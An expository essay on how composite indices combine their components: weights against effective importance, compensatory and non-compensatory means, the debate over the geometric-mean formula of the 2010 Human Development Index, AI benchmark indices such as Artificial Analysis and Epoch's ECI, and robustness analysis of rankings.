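Comparing weights with shares of variance is a little unfair to the builders, because variance depends on the square of a weight. Even if all components are standardised and uncorrelated, one with a weight of 20% has four times the importance of one with a weight of 10%. Squaring therefore spreads the importance values further apart than the weights whenever the weights are unequal. This can't explain the HDI result, where the importance values were closer together than the weights.

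### Targets that no sensible weights can reach

A builder often can't close such a gap by adjusting the weights. Suppose two standardised components have a correlation of 0.8, and the second should be half as important as the first. If the second component's weight is zero, the index consists entirely of the first, but the second still has a squared correlation of 0.64 with the index. Its importance therefore can't fall below 64% of the first component's unless its weight is negative. To reach 50%, the weights would have to be 1.27 and −0.27.

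A negative weight means that a country loses points by improving, which no builder could defend in public. Paruolo and colleagues proved that, for a weighted average, only one set of weights reaches a given target for the components' importance, if importance is measured by squared correlations. If that set contains a negative weight, no acceptable set of weights reaches the target. They looked for the weights that would reach the target in five of their six indices, leaving out the 2010 HDI, and only the Sustainable Society Index had a set without negative weights.

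Becker, Saisana and colleagues extended the search to curved relationships in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017). One of their cases was the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index gives a weight of 40% to reporting practices and 20% to each of three other components, but reporting practices had only 30% of the total importance. Raising this to 40% required weights of 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for "safeguards and quality controls". When the search allowed only positive weights, it put almost all the weight on reporting practices, and their importance still reached only 37%.

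Adjusting the weights worked much better for the Water Retention Index, which describes how well land in Europe holds water. Its five components were weakly correlated. With equal weights, their shares of importance ranged from 10% to 31%. New weights between 10% and 29% gave each component exactly a fifth of the importance.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes a general formula for keeping the intended shares. The builder standardises the components and multiplies the vector of intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. If the intended weights are the square roots of the desired variance shares, the components' importance will be in the desired proportions. In the dean's second case, the formula gives publications a weight of 46% and the other two components 27% each, and each of the three then has an effective importance of 0.46.

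Beauducel and Kock tested the formula on simulated data and suggest using it for exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds that often follow an index. For standardised components, it is the same solution that Paruolo and his colleagues had already found, and it can produce the same negative weights. Beauducel and Kock don't discuss this. The multipliers also depend on the correlations, so adding a few countries could change how many points a year of schooling adds to a country's score, even though they present the formula as a way to keep the properties of the data from distorting weights chosen on theoretical grounds.

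### Does a weight have to mean a share of variance?

A more basic objection to all these corrections is that the weights in a weighted average set trade-offs. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one component makes up for losing a unit of the other. With equal weights, the dean's formula treats one unit of publications as worth one unit of teaching, whatever the variances and correlations are. If she intended that trade-off, the formula does what she wanted, and a low effective importance for teaching only means that her staff differ little in how well they teach.

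Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, want builders to set weights with the trade-offs in mind and to respect people's own preferences between the dimensions. One way to learn these preferences is conjoint analysis, a method from market research. People choose between whole scenarios, such as a longer life with less income or a shorter one with more, and the researcher works out the trade-offs from their choices. The Joint Research Centre favours more investment in data on preferences, but warns that such measures need a lot of data and are hard to get right.

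Paruolo and colleagues agree that weights in a weighted average are trade-offs. They object that builders ask experts how important each component is, then use the answers as if the experts had been setting exchange rates. This seems right, and it means that many of the gaps they found are mistakes in how builders describe the formulas, not in the formulas themselves. A newspaper that tells readers teaching makes up 20% of a university ranking is misleading them if teaching hardly affects the order. But a government that has decided what a year of life is worth in income has no reason to revise that value just because life expectancies have become more similar.

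Some index developers explicitly aim to give components balanced influence. According to Becker and colleagues, the developers of the Global Innovation Index have used weights of 0.5 and 1 as "scaling coefficients" since 2012 so that its components explain similar amounts of variance. Because the developers state this purpose, readers can see that a weight of 0.5 is a correction, not a judgement that the component matters half as much.

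### A saturated benchmark

Capability indices have a version of the dean's first problem that gets worse as models improve. Suppose an index is the simple average of two benchmarks whose scores are independent. On the first, models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The second is saturated, meaning that nearly all the models are close to the maximum, and its standard deviation is 1.5 points. The benchmarks contribute these amounts to the variance of the index:

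- First benchmark: 0.5² × 15² = 56.25
- Saturated benchmark: 0.5² × 1.5² = 0.5625

The first benchmark contributes 99% of the variance in the index and the second 1%, though each has a stated weight of 50%. If the scores follow normal distributions, the index puts about 97% of pairs of models in the same order as the first benchmark alone would. For example, a model with scores of 65% and 95% ranks above one with 60% and 98%, by 80 to 79, even though it makes two and a half times as many errors on the second benchmark.

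The saturated benchmark may have been the most important one when the index began. Its weight hasn't changed, but it now has almost no effect on the ranking. Much the same would happen to a country index if every country reached the upper goalpost on one component.

Standardising both benchmarks would bring their influence back in line with their stated weights, but one point on the saturated benchmark would then count as much as ten points on the other. The remaining differences between models on the saturated benchmark may be mostly luck. If it has 200 questions and a typical model gets 97% right, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, enough to account for roughly two thirds of the observed variance. Standardising would largely magnify noise, so it makes more sense to replace the benchmark with a harder one.

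Whether the low importance is a fault depends on how people use the index. A benchmark that all the current leading models pass is little help in choosing among them, but someone following progress since 2023 would want to keep it because older models did much worse. If the data include those older models, the benchmark's scores vary widely and its effective importance is much higher, even though the formula and weight are unchanged. A builder who publishes effective importance should therefore say which models it refers to.

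### Several benchmarks that measure much the same thing

The dean's second problem arises when benchmarks overlap. Suppose an index has five standardised benchmarks, each with a weight of 20%. Four test coding and have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the fifth tests writing, which is uncorrelated with coding. Each coding benchmark then has an effective importance of 0.87, compared with 0.06 for the writing benchmark. Together, the coding benchmarks account for 94% of the index's variance, so they act like a single component with a very large weight.

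Artificial Analysis groups benchmarks into categories with fixed weights, so adding more coding benchmarks doesn't increase coding's total weight. But benchmarks in different categories can still measure the same skill. The company's index has one command-line benchmark under coding and another under science. If scores on both depend mainly on how well a model works on the command line, that skill has a weight of 25%, which the list of categories doesn't show.

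But a high correlation doesn't prove that one of two benchmarks is redundant. The OECD's example is an index of how ready firms are for online business. The share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still describe different aspects of readiness. The OECD therefore wants builders to consider what the components measure as well as how they correlate. For capability indices, it would help to check whether two benchmarks still correlate among models of similar overall strength. Data covering several years include both weak models, which fail most tests, and strong ones, which pass most, so almost any two benchmarks look similar.

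### Influence without stated weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no stated weights, but some of its benchmarks still influence the result more than others. A similar method is used for country data, which the OECD calls an unobserved components model. It also treats the components as imperfect measures of a quantity that can't be observed directly, and gives less weight to those with larger errors. If one component's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and another's have a standard deviation of 10, the first gets four times the weight.

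Epoch AI likewise estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, and a noisy benchmark should move a model's estimated capability less than a precise one. Benchmarks also differ in slope. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope than WeirdML, so it separates models better near the difficulty level that the two share, but WeirdML separates them better far above that level. Epoch's formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 175 will outscore one with an ECI of 165 by 1.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 8.7 on WeirdML. A benchmark's influence in the ECI therefore depends on which models one compares, so no single list of weights could express it.

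The ECI handles saturation better than a simple average does. When all the leading models score near 100% on a benchmark, including it in an average shrinks the differences between them, while the ECI can rely on harder benchmarks to tell them apart.

Overlap between benchmarks is still a problem. Epoch's statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty, slope and noise, but otherwise treats each of a model's scores as independent evidence of one capability. If Epoch added five similar coding benchmarks, a model that was unusually good at coding would beat its expected score on all five, and Epoch's method would treat this as five independent signs of higher general capability. The model's ECI would probably rise, and its interval would be too narrow.

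## Should strength in one component make up for weakness in another?

In a weighted average, a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. Statisticians call this compensation, and the rate at which one component offsets another is the implied trade-off. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, a model that loses one percentage point on FrontierCode can make up for it by gaining three on GDP.pdf.

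That rate stays the same even for a model that can hardly code. Munda and Nardo (2005) point out in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that a sustainability index built this way lets enough economic growth make up for any amount of environmental destruction, and lets clean air make up for a loss of drinking water. Index builders who don't want to allow such trade-offs need a different formula.

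### Four ways to combine the same scores

The invented countries in this table have values between 0 and 1 on three equally weighted components. The last column shows how many of the other three each country beats on at least two components.

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2 |
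| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 3 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A above B because A's excellent health and education outweigh its low income. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three components, ranks B above A. It still lets strong components make up for a weak one, but the lower a component is, the more the others must rise to offset a further drop of the same size. If one component halves, another has to double to keep the score the same.

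The minimum allows no compensation, so C ranks first with three mediocre values. Taking the minimum also discards most of the data, so health in A could fall from 1.00 to 0.30 without changing A's score.

Pairwise majority methods go back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting. Each component counts as a weighted vote for whichever of two countries scores higher on it, and the country with more total weight ranks higher. Munda and Nardo recommend these methods to builders who want weights to express importance instead of trade-offs, because the weight of a vote measures how much that component counts.

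Munda and Nardo call such methods non-compensatory, which is a little misleading. Although the method stops a huge lead on one component from outweighing small deficits on two others, it still lets two small leads make up for a huge deficit. D beats all the others despite its very low health score, and would still do so if that score fell to zero.

The same thing happens with real data. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* (Natoli, Feeny and colleagues, 2024) applied a pairwise method to the 2020 HDI, and Singapore rose from 11th to 3rd. It beat nearly every other country on life expectancy and income, so its weaker education no longer held it back. Natoli and colleagues see this as an improvement because Singapore does better on two of three equally important components. But someone who worries that wealth hides poor schooling would presumably want the opposite result.

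Pairwise methods can also produce cycles. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z on health, Y, Z, X on education and Z, X, Y on income. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two components to one. The usual solution is to choose the ranking that agrees with as many of the pairwise votes as possible, but several rankings may tie. Natoli and colleagues broke such ties by moving a weight of π/100 from one component to another.

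Circular rankings are a more serious problem for an index that tracks change. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with three pollutants. Their levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the three rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, so pollution seems to get worse each time. But two of the three are lower in the third year than in the first.

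### The HDI's new formula

Since 2010, UNDP has calculated the HDI as the geometric mean of its three dimensions instead of the arithmetic mean. Critics had objected to the old formula for almost twenty years. The economist Meghnad Desai wrote in 1991 that simple addition implied perfect substitution between the dimensions, which could "hardly be appropriate" (quoted in Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

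UNDP gave the same reason in its 2010 report, adding that the geometric mean "captures how well rounded a country's performance is". In *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodriguez (2010), who led the report's research team, gave the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic. He argued that it should surely put more emphasis on health than before, but under the old formula an extra year of life expectancy counted exactly as much as when people were healthy.

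The change also altered something that UNDP didn't discuss: the price that the HDI implicitly puts on a year of life.

### The price of a year of life

Let *L* be life expectancy and *Y* income per head, with goalposts *L*min, *L*max, *Y*min and *Y*max. The price of a year of life is the effect of one more year on the index divided by the effect of one more dollar.

For the geometric mean, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the HDI, which has the same trade-offs:

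ln HDI = ⅓ [ln(*L* − *L*min) + ln(ln *Y* − ln *Y*min) + ln(education)] + constant

An extra year raises this by 1 / [3(*L* − *L*min)], and an extra dollar raises it by 1 / [3*Y*(ln *Y* − ln *Y*min)]. Dividing the first by the second gives

price of a year (geometric) = *Y*(ln *Y* − ln *Y*min) / (*L* − *L*min)

For the arithmetic mean, an extra year adds 1 / [3(*L*max − *L*min)] and an extra dollar adds 1 / [3*Y*(ln *Y*max − ln *Y*min)], so

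price of a year (arithmetic) = *Y*(ln *Y*max − ln *Y*min) / (*L*max − *L*min)

With UNDP's present goalposts of 20 and 85 years and $100 and $75,000, the second formula always gives 10.2% of income. The first gives a share that depends on how rich and how healthy the country is. Here are both for three invented countries:

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per head | Price of a year, arithmetic | Price of a year, geometric |
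|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 50 | $200 | $20 (10.2% of income) | $4.62 (2.3%) |
| Poor | 60 | $1,000 | $102 (10.2%) | $58 (5.8%) |
| Rich | 82 | $60,000 | $6,111 (10.2%) | $6,191 (10.3%) |

Switching to the geometric mean hardly changes the price of a year of life in the rich country, but cuts it by more than 40% in the poor country and by more than three quarters in the very poor one. This is because the geometric mean favors balance. The poor country's scaled value is 0.62 for health but only 0.35 for income, so a gain in scaled income raises its score more than an equal gain in scaled health.

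### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated these prices from the data in UNDP's 2010 report. In Zimbabwe, a year of life expectancy was worth $0.51, less than 0.3% of income per head. A policy that raised average income there by 52 cents a year but shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI. The next lowest price was $5.51, in Liberia, and the price in the richest countries was about $9,000. The new formula had lowered the price in all but eight of the 169 countries.

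In the richest country, the extra income needed to match an additional year of life was over 17,000 times that in the poorest, although income was only 460 times as high. Rodriguez replied that this ratio was no cause for concern because the HDI is an index of capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not of welfare. He argued that the index uses the logarithm of income because extra money adds little to capabilities in rich countries, so it takes a lot of money there to match a year of life. He also calculated that the new formula had lowered sub-Saharan Africa's HDI only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

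In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion asked why UNDP had removed perfect substitution if trade-offs didn't matter, since the degree of substitution describes a trade-off. This objection seems unanswerable. He also denied that the logarithm explained the whole gap. The formulas above show that each side was partly right. With an arithmetic mean, the price is a fixed share of income, so the logarithm alone would produce a ratio of 460. The geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of about 37.

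However, the price was as low as 51 cents largely because Zimbabwe's income, $176 per head, happened to be just above the 2010 lower goalpost of $163. Had UNDP used today's $100, the term ln *Y* − ln *Y*min would have been 0.565 instead of 0.077, and the price would have been about $3.76, which is still only 2% of income. Ravallion's argument holds without the most extreme case, because the price also falls a lot in the table's poor country, whose income is ten times the goalpost.

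The argument continued in a journal. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) defended the index at length in *The HDI 2010*, and Ravallion replied in *The human development index* that some of its faults were old and some new.

### Ravallion's alternative

Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, had also offered a replacement, based on an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. If *h*, *e* and *i* are the scaled values for health, education and income, it is

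(*h*ʳ + *e*ʳ + *i*ʳ) / 3

with an exponent *r* between 0 and 1. An exponent below 1 makes each component count for less as it rises, so improvements where a country is weak are worth more. Ravallion's version leaves out the logarithm of income. With *r* = 0.5 and the present goalposts, a year of life is worth $161 in the poor country from the table and $1,055 in the rich one. That is 16% and 1.8% of income, so poor countries now give up the larger share.

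Rodriguez objected that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for dropping the logarithm. Eduardo Zambrano, another economist, objected on more practical grounds. He had already defended the 2010 formula in *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, arguing that the competing indices mostly agree on the ranking and that the HDI does better where they disagree. He then accepted in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (2017) that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but found that the HDI still gives more sensible rankings.

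One likely reason for this is that Ravallion's index doesn't take the logarithm of income. With *r* = 0.5, an increase in income from $40,000 to $75,000 adds 0.09 to the index, nearly three times what it would add to an arithmetic mean with logged income. That would favor countries that are rich but not especially healthy or educated. An index builder who checks only the trade-offs, or only the ranking, could miss a problem that the other check would reveal.

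### Does a year count for less in a poor country?

Sudhir Anand's main objection concerns the value of an extra year of life expectancy in index points rather than dollars. Under the old formula, an extra year added the same amount to any country's HDI, which is 0.0051 with the present goalposts. Under the geometric mean, the amount depends on the other components. If education is 0.4 in the table's poor country and 0.9 in the rich one, an extra year adds 0.0037 to the poor country's HDI and 0.0051 to the rich country's. Anand thinks this violates the "universality of life claims", the principle that a year of life has the same value whoever lives it. He wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean.

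Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, disagrees. Anyone who could live an extra year would rather live it with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so the year adds more to a life in Italy. That doesn't make saving lives in Italy more important, because importance depends on how much priority the world gives to people who are worse off. A list of national HDIs doesn't include that priority, so Fleurbaey suggests that UNDP publish a separate assessment of the world as a whole that does.

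The arithmetic supports him. In percentage terms, the extra year raises the HDI by 0.83% in the poor country and by 0.54% in the rich one. If UNDP published the logarithm of the HDI, every ranking and every trade-off would stay the same, but the year would now count for more in the poor country. Anand's objection therefore applies to people who compare gains in HDI points between countries, and not to the order in which the formula puts them. (He is right that the old HDI was easier to take apart. One could say what share of a country's score came from health, which isn't possible with a geometric mean, only with its logarithm.)

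Going back to the arithmetic mean wouldn't resolve Ravallion's objection either, since a year would still be worth 60 times as much money in the rich country as in the poor one. Fleurbaey's point about global priorities doesn't apply to Ravallion's example of a government choosing between income and health for its own people.

Another part of Fleurbaey's paper helps explain the low prices in very poor countries. Economists often assume that the value of a life is the number of years lived multiplied by the value of what a person consumes each year, *L* × *U*(*c*). If *U* is the logarithm of income relative to a subsistence level, the price of a year is *Y*(ln *Y* − ln *Y*min) / *L*. The geometric HDI gives the same formula, except that it divides by *L* − 20 instead of *L*. These low prices therefore aren't absurd, because they follow from assuming that a year at bare subsistence adds little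 to a life.

UNDP can't easily use this defence, though, because Rodriguez insisted that the HDI doesn't measure welfare. The defence would also work only if an extra year of life were worth nothing at an income of $100, and UNDP chose that figure for other reasons.

On the whole, the case for penalising imbalance seems good, and Anand's objection to it seems weak. Ravallion's complaint is stronger. UNDP sharply lowered the value its index gave to an extra year of life in poor countries, and readers found out only because an outsider did the calculation.

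### Averages that depend on the units

Another argument for the geometric mean, unrelated to balance, is that the choice of units can't change whether it rises or falls, as it can with the arithmetic mean. Welsch illustrates the problem with Dutch pollution data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255. If phosphorus is instead measured in units of 100 tonnes, its values are 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

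The geometric mean falls by 1.8% in both cases. Changing the unit multiplies every phosphorus value by 10, which multiplies the geometric mean by √10 in both years, so the percentage change stays the same.

Which averages are safe in this sense depends on the kind of data, as Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out:

- Weights and other quantities with a natural zero, each in its own unit: the geometric mean, with or without weights, gives an order that doesn't depend on the units.
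- Quantities that share a unit but may have different zero points: the arithmetic mean is safe.
- Quantities such as temperature, where both the zero point and the unit are arbitrary and differ between components: no average is safe, and the only consistent order comes from using one component and ignoring the rest.

The last result also holds for indices that mix different types of variables. For example, some water quality indices combine temperature with amounts of pollutants, and whatever the formula, the index value depends on the measurement scales chosen.

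Normalisation doesn't remove the problem, since it is itself a choice of units. With an arithmetic mean, the formula for the price of a year of life contains the upper goalposts, so raising *L*max would lower that price and could reorder countries. With a geometric mean, the formula contains only the lower goalposts, and raising an upper goalpost multiplies every country's HDI by the same number, at least if no country is above the cap. If Artificial Analysis used a geometric mean, it could likewise raise the upper bound for AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings without reversing the order of any two models below the current bound. Changing a lower goalpost can affect the order under both means.

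Computer engineers had the same argument in the 1980s, when comparing machines by their speed on a set of test programs. Fleming and Wallace, in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), argued that averaging normalised results with the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. Suppose machine X runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 40, while machine Y takes 20 seconds for each. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the machines tie whichever one is used as the reference.

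This is consistent, but it isn't always what a buyer wants to know. Someone who runs each program once a day waits 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y, so Y is better for them. The choice of mean was only part of the engineers' problem. They had also converted the times to ratios, which discarded the actual running times, even though these were all in seconds and could be added directly.

Welsch also notes that a formula chosen for its independence of units brings trade-offs that a builder may not agree with. And the argument is weaker for benchmarks than it looks, because percentages have two natural zeros, no successes and no errors. Suppose model P solves 99% of the tasks on one benchmark and 50% on another, and model Q solves 90% and 60%. The geometric mean of the success rates is 70% for P and 73% for Q, which favors Q, but the geometric mean of the error rates is 7% for P and 20% for Q,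 which favors P. The arithmetic mean puts Q slightly ahead either way.

### Near zero

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it works poorly when values are near zero. Anand gives the example of a country with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Its geometric mean is 0 and stays 0 if the first value rises to 0.8, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. UNDP had said that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed, but its formula, the geometric mean, does not reflect this change.

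Zimbabwe in 2010 was close to this case, with a scaled income of about 0.01. Anand cites a calculation by Ravallion that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, through health alone.

Fleurbaey thinks people exaggerate this problem. If the other two components are at 0.5, the HDI rises by less than 3 points for each point on the low component, unless that component is below 0.02. But Zimbabwe's lowest component was below 0.02. Fleurbaey has a better answer, which is that a builder who uses a geometric mean should set each component's zero at a level so bad that the other components don't matter. He doubts that zero years of schooling is that bad, since people who can't read may still have a rich life and nearly everyone learns something from their family. He would therefore set the zero for schooling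 at a negative number of years.

A builder can also choose something in between. Both means belong to the family

((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. Any *p* between 0 and 1 penalises imbalance without reducing the index to zero when one component is zero. Chakravarty's formula with exponent *r* ranks countries in the same order as the power mean with *p* = *r*. So apart from the logarithm of income, Ravallion's proposal was a compromise between the arithmetic mean of the old HDI and the geometric mean of the new one.

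### Scores for general intelligence

The same dispute has arisen in AI. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that compares AI systems with well-educated adults on broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The score is an equally weighted average of the results. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) calls it "non-compensatory in spirit", since strength in other abilities is not supposed to hide a severe deficit in one. But an arithmetic mean does hide such a deficit, so Fourati has proposed replacing the mean.

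Suppose a system scores 90% on nine of ten abilities and fails completely on the tenth, for example because it can't form lasting memories. These are its overall scores if the tenth ability is at 0% or at 1%:

| Formula | Tenth ability at 0% | Tenth ability at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 81% | 81% |
| In between (*p* = 0.5) | 73% | 75% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 57% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% |

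If the overall score is supposed to measure generality, 81% seems too generous for a system that can't remember anything. But a formula that jumps from 0% to 57% when the memory score rises by one percentage point isn't usable, especially since that point may be luck. The compromise with *p* = 0.5 avoids the jump, but it penalizes the lack of memory fairly mildly.

Chojecki's own index is a weighted geometric mean of ten scaled quantities, including planning, memory, and how well a system controls a physical body. He wants it to penalise lopsided systems. The lower goalpost for each quantity is normally a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned language model, and anything below it counts as 0. With a plain geometric mean, a system that beat the baseline on nine quantities and only matched it on the tenth would score 0 overall, even though matching a strong baseline is far less serious than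 the kind of catastrophe Fleurbaey had in mind.

Hard benchmarks with few tasks would cause similar trouble. The Intelligence Index includes CritPt, which has 40 problems and a weight of 10%. If Artificial Analysis switched to a geometric mean with the same weights, solving two of these problems instead of one would help a model as much as raising its FrontierCode score from 50% to 79%. Under the current weighted average, solving the extra problem helps as much as gaining 1.7 percentage points on FrontierCode.

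In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a good result on one benchmark also offsets a bad result on another, but only because both count as evidence about a single underlying capability. If that capability is real, nobody has to decide how much skill in coding should make up for a lack of skill in writing. Otherwise, the ECI has implied trade-offs like any other index, and they are harder to see.

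### Matching the mean to the purpose

The choice is easier for AI models than for countries, because we can ask what a user will do with the model. Suppose model M solves all coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks, while model N solves 78% and 80%. A company with equal numbers of separate coding and writing tasks would complete 80% of them with M and 79% with N. The arithmetic mean is the right measure for this company, and the compensation it allows is appropriate, because an extra completed coding task does make up for a failed writing task.

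Another company has projects that each need one coding task and one writing task, and a project is useless if either fails. If failures are independent, M completes 60% of the projects and N completes 62%. These rates are the products of each model's two scores, and the geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product. A model that can't write will never finish a project, so here a score of zero on one component should produce an index of zero.

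The minimum suits a regulator or customer who requires a certain standard in every area, such as a hospital that won't accept a model with dangerous gaps in any specialty. It needs precise tests, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. When the concern is misuse, and any one of several abilities would be enough to do serious harm, the highest score matters most, and all four methods in the first table would hide it.

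Pairwise majority is defensible when a builder trusts the order of the scores but not the distances between them, as with judges who can say which of two essays is better but not by how much. Even then, it suits only rankings of a fixed set of models, because its comparisons over time can form cycles.

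## How much does a ranking depend on choices its builders could have made differently?

In the previous section, four ways of combining the same scores put four different countries first. Anyone who publishes an index has to choose one method of combining scores, and usually also has to make choices about components, missing values, scaling and weights. In a robustness analysis, the analyst recomputes the index under other defensible choices to see which results stay the same.

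### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from errors in the data. In 2000, UNDP put Portugal's HDI for 1975 at 0.73, below Venezuela's. By 2006 it had revised the 1975 figure to 0.79, well above Venezuela's. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer use this example in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* to show how much figures that seem settled can change.

Sampling error arises because a test covers only some of the tasks it could have included. The CritPt benchmark in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has 40 problems. If a model can solve half of all problems of this kind, its score on 40 of them has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. At a weight of 10%, that adds 0.8 points of noise to the index.

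Construction uncertainty would remain even with perfect data and unlimited tests. No measurement can show whether UNDP should use an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Index builders can address this uncertainty only by showing readers what the other choices would have produced.

### How to do a robustness analysis

The analyst first lists the choices and the defensible alternatives for each. For an index with six components, the alternatives might be seven sets of components (all six, or any five), two treatments of missing values, three scaling formulas, four sets of weights and two means. That makes 336 possible indices. If the weights can take any value within a range, the number of possible indices is infinite, so the analyst draws combinations at random, often thousands. For each draw, the analyst recomputes the index and records every unit's rank.

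The four countries from the previous section make a small example. Suppose the builder could have used either mean and could have given the three components equal weights or raised one of them to 40%, with 30% for each of the others. That gives eight rankings:

| Weights | Order with arithmetic mean | Average rank shift | Order with geometric mean | Average rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A, B, D, C | 0 | B, A, C, D | 1 |
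| 40% on health | A, B, C, D | 0.5 | B, A, C, D | 1 |
| 40% on education | A, B, D, C | 0 | B, A, C, D | 1 |
| 40% on income | A, B, D, C | 0 | B, C, A, D | 1.5 |

The average rank shift is the average number of places countries move from the published ranking, which here uses equal weights and the arithmetic mean. Country A ranks between 1st and 3rd, B between 1st and 2nd, C between 2nd and 4th, and D between 3rd and 4th. B ranks above both C and D in all eight rankings, and A always ranks above D. Whether A ranks above B depends entirely on which mean is used.

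To find which choice matters most, the analyst can then apply the formula for effective importance, replacing the component with a choice and the index with the average rank shift. The choice of mean accounts for 84% of the variance in the rank shift and the choice of weights for 5%. The remaining 11% is an interaction, where the effect of one choice depends on the other. Only extra weight on health changes the order under the arithmetic mean, while only extra weight on income changes it under the geometric mean.

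Changing one choice at a time would miss how the choices interact. Starting from the published ranking, moving weight to income leaves the ranking unchanged, and switching to the geometric mean moves countries by one place on average. Doing both moves them by one and a half places on average. The OECD handbook therefore reports two figures for each choice in its technology example: the share due to the choice alone, and a "total effect" that includes its interactions with other choices. In the table, the total effect of the weights is 16%, three times the share due to the weights alone.

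### Universities, innovation and responsible AI

In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) applied this approach to the most popular world university rankings, including the one from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They found that the rankings are sensitive to the set of components and to choices such as the weights and the type of mean. *Higher Education Rankings*, an earlier report by Saisana and D'Hombres for the Joint Research Centre, covered the 88 universities that appeared in both the Shanghai ranking and the British one from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Even with all twelve components of the two rankings combined, the plausible ranks of about 50 universities were spread too widely to give them a meaningful position. The Shanghai ranking was reliable at the very top, but the order below that depended heavily on how the index was built.

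University rankings are often more stable at the top than in the middle. A university that leads on nearly every component stays near the top whatever the weights are. In the middle, many universities have similar totals but different strengths, so a small change in the formula can move one of them a long way.

The Global Innovation Index is a good example of how to make such checks routine. The 2025 edition covers 139 economies, and its 78 components form 21 groups, seven pillars, two sub-indices and one overall score. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*. For earlier editions, JRC auditors drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the seven pillars and combined each set with two treatments of missing data and two types of mean. The audit appears as an appendix to the ranking, so readers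 don't have to wait for researchers to test the ranking later.

The most detailed recent case is *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which scores 135 countries on how they govern AI. Policies and government initiatives get 60% of the weight, the work of civil society organisations 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30%. An audit compared the published ranking with 47 alternatives. Of these, 42 were the possible combinations of seven scaling formulas, three sets of weights and two types of mean. The other five used only ranks or pairwise comparisons, and four of those ignored the index's division into pillars.

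The scaling formula made little difference. Equal weights mattered more, since they raise civil society's share from a tenth to a third. The geometric mean mattered most, especially together with equal weights, because many countries have zeros on some components. It mattered most even though the auditors had reduced its effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. With two equally weighted pillars at 0 and 100, the arithmetic mean is 50, the ordinary geometric mean is 0, and the auditors' version is 37.

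Dropping single components had much less effect. Leaving out the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by 34 places in total, or a quarter of a place on average. Missing data mattered for only a few countries. Both Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more when the auditors changed how they filled the gaps.

Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for every country. Norway is always 1st and South Sudan always 135th. China is ranked 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is ranked 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. China is near the best rank in its range and South Africa is near the worst in its own, so readers can see from the ranges, but not from the ranks alone, that the builders' choices happened to suit China and not South Africa.

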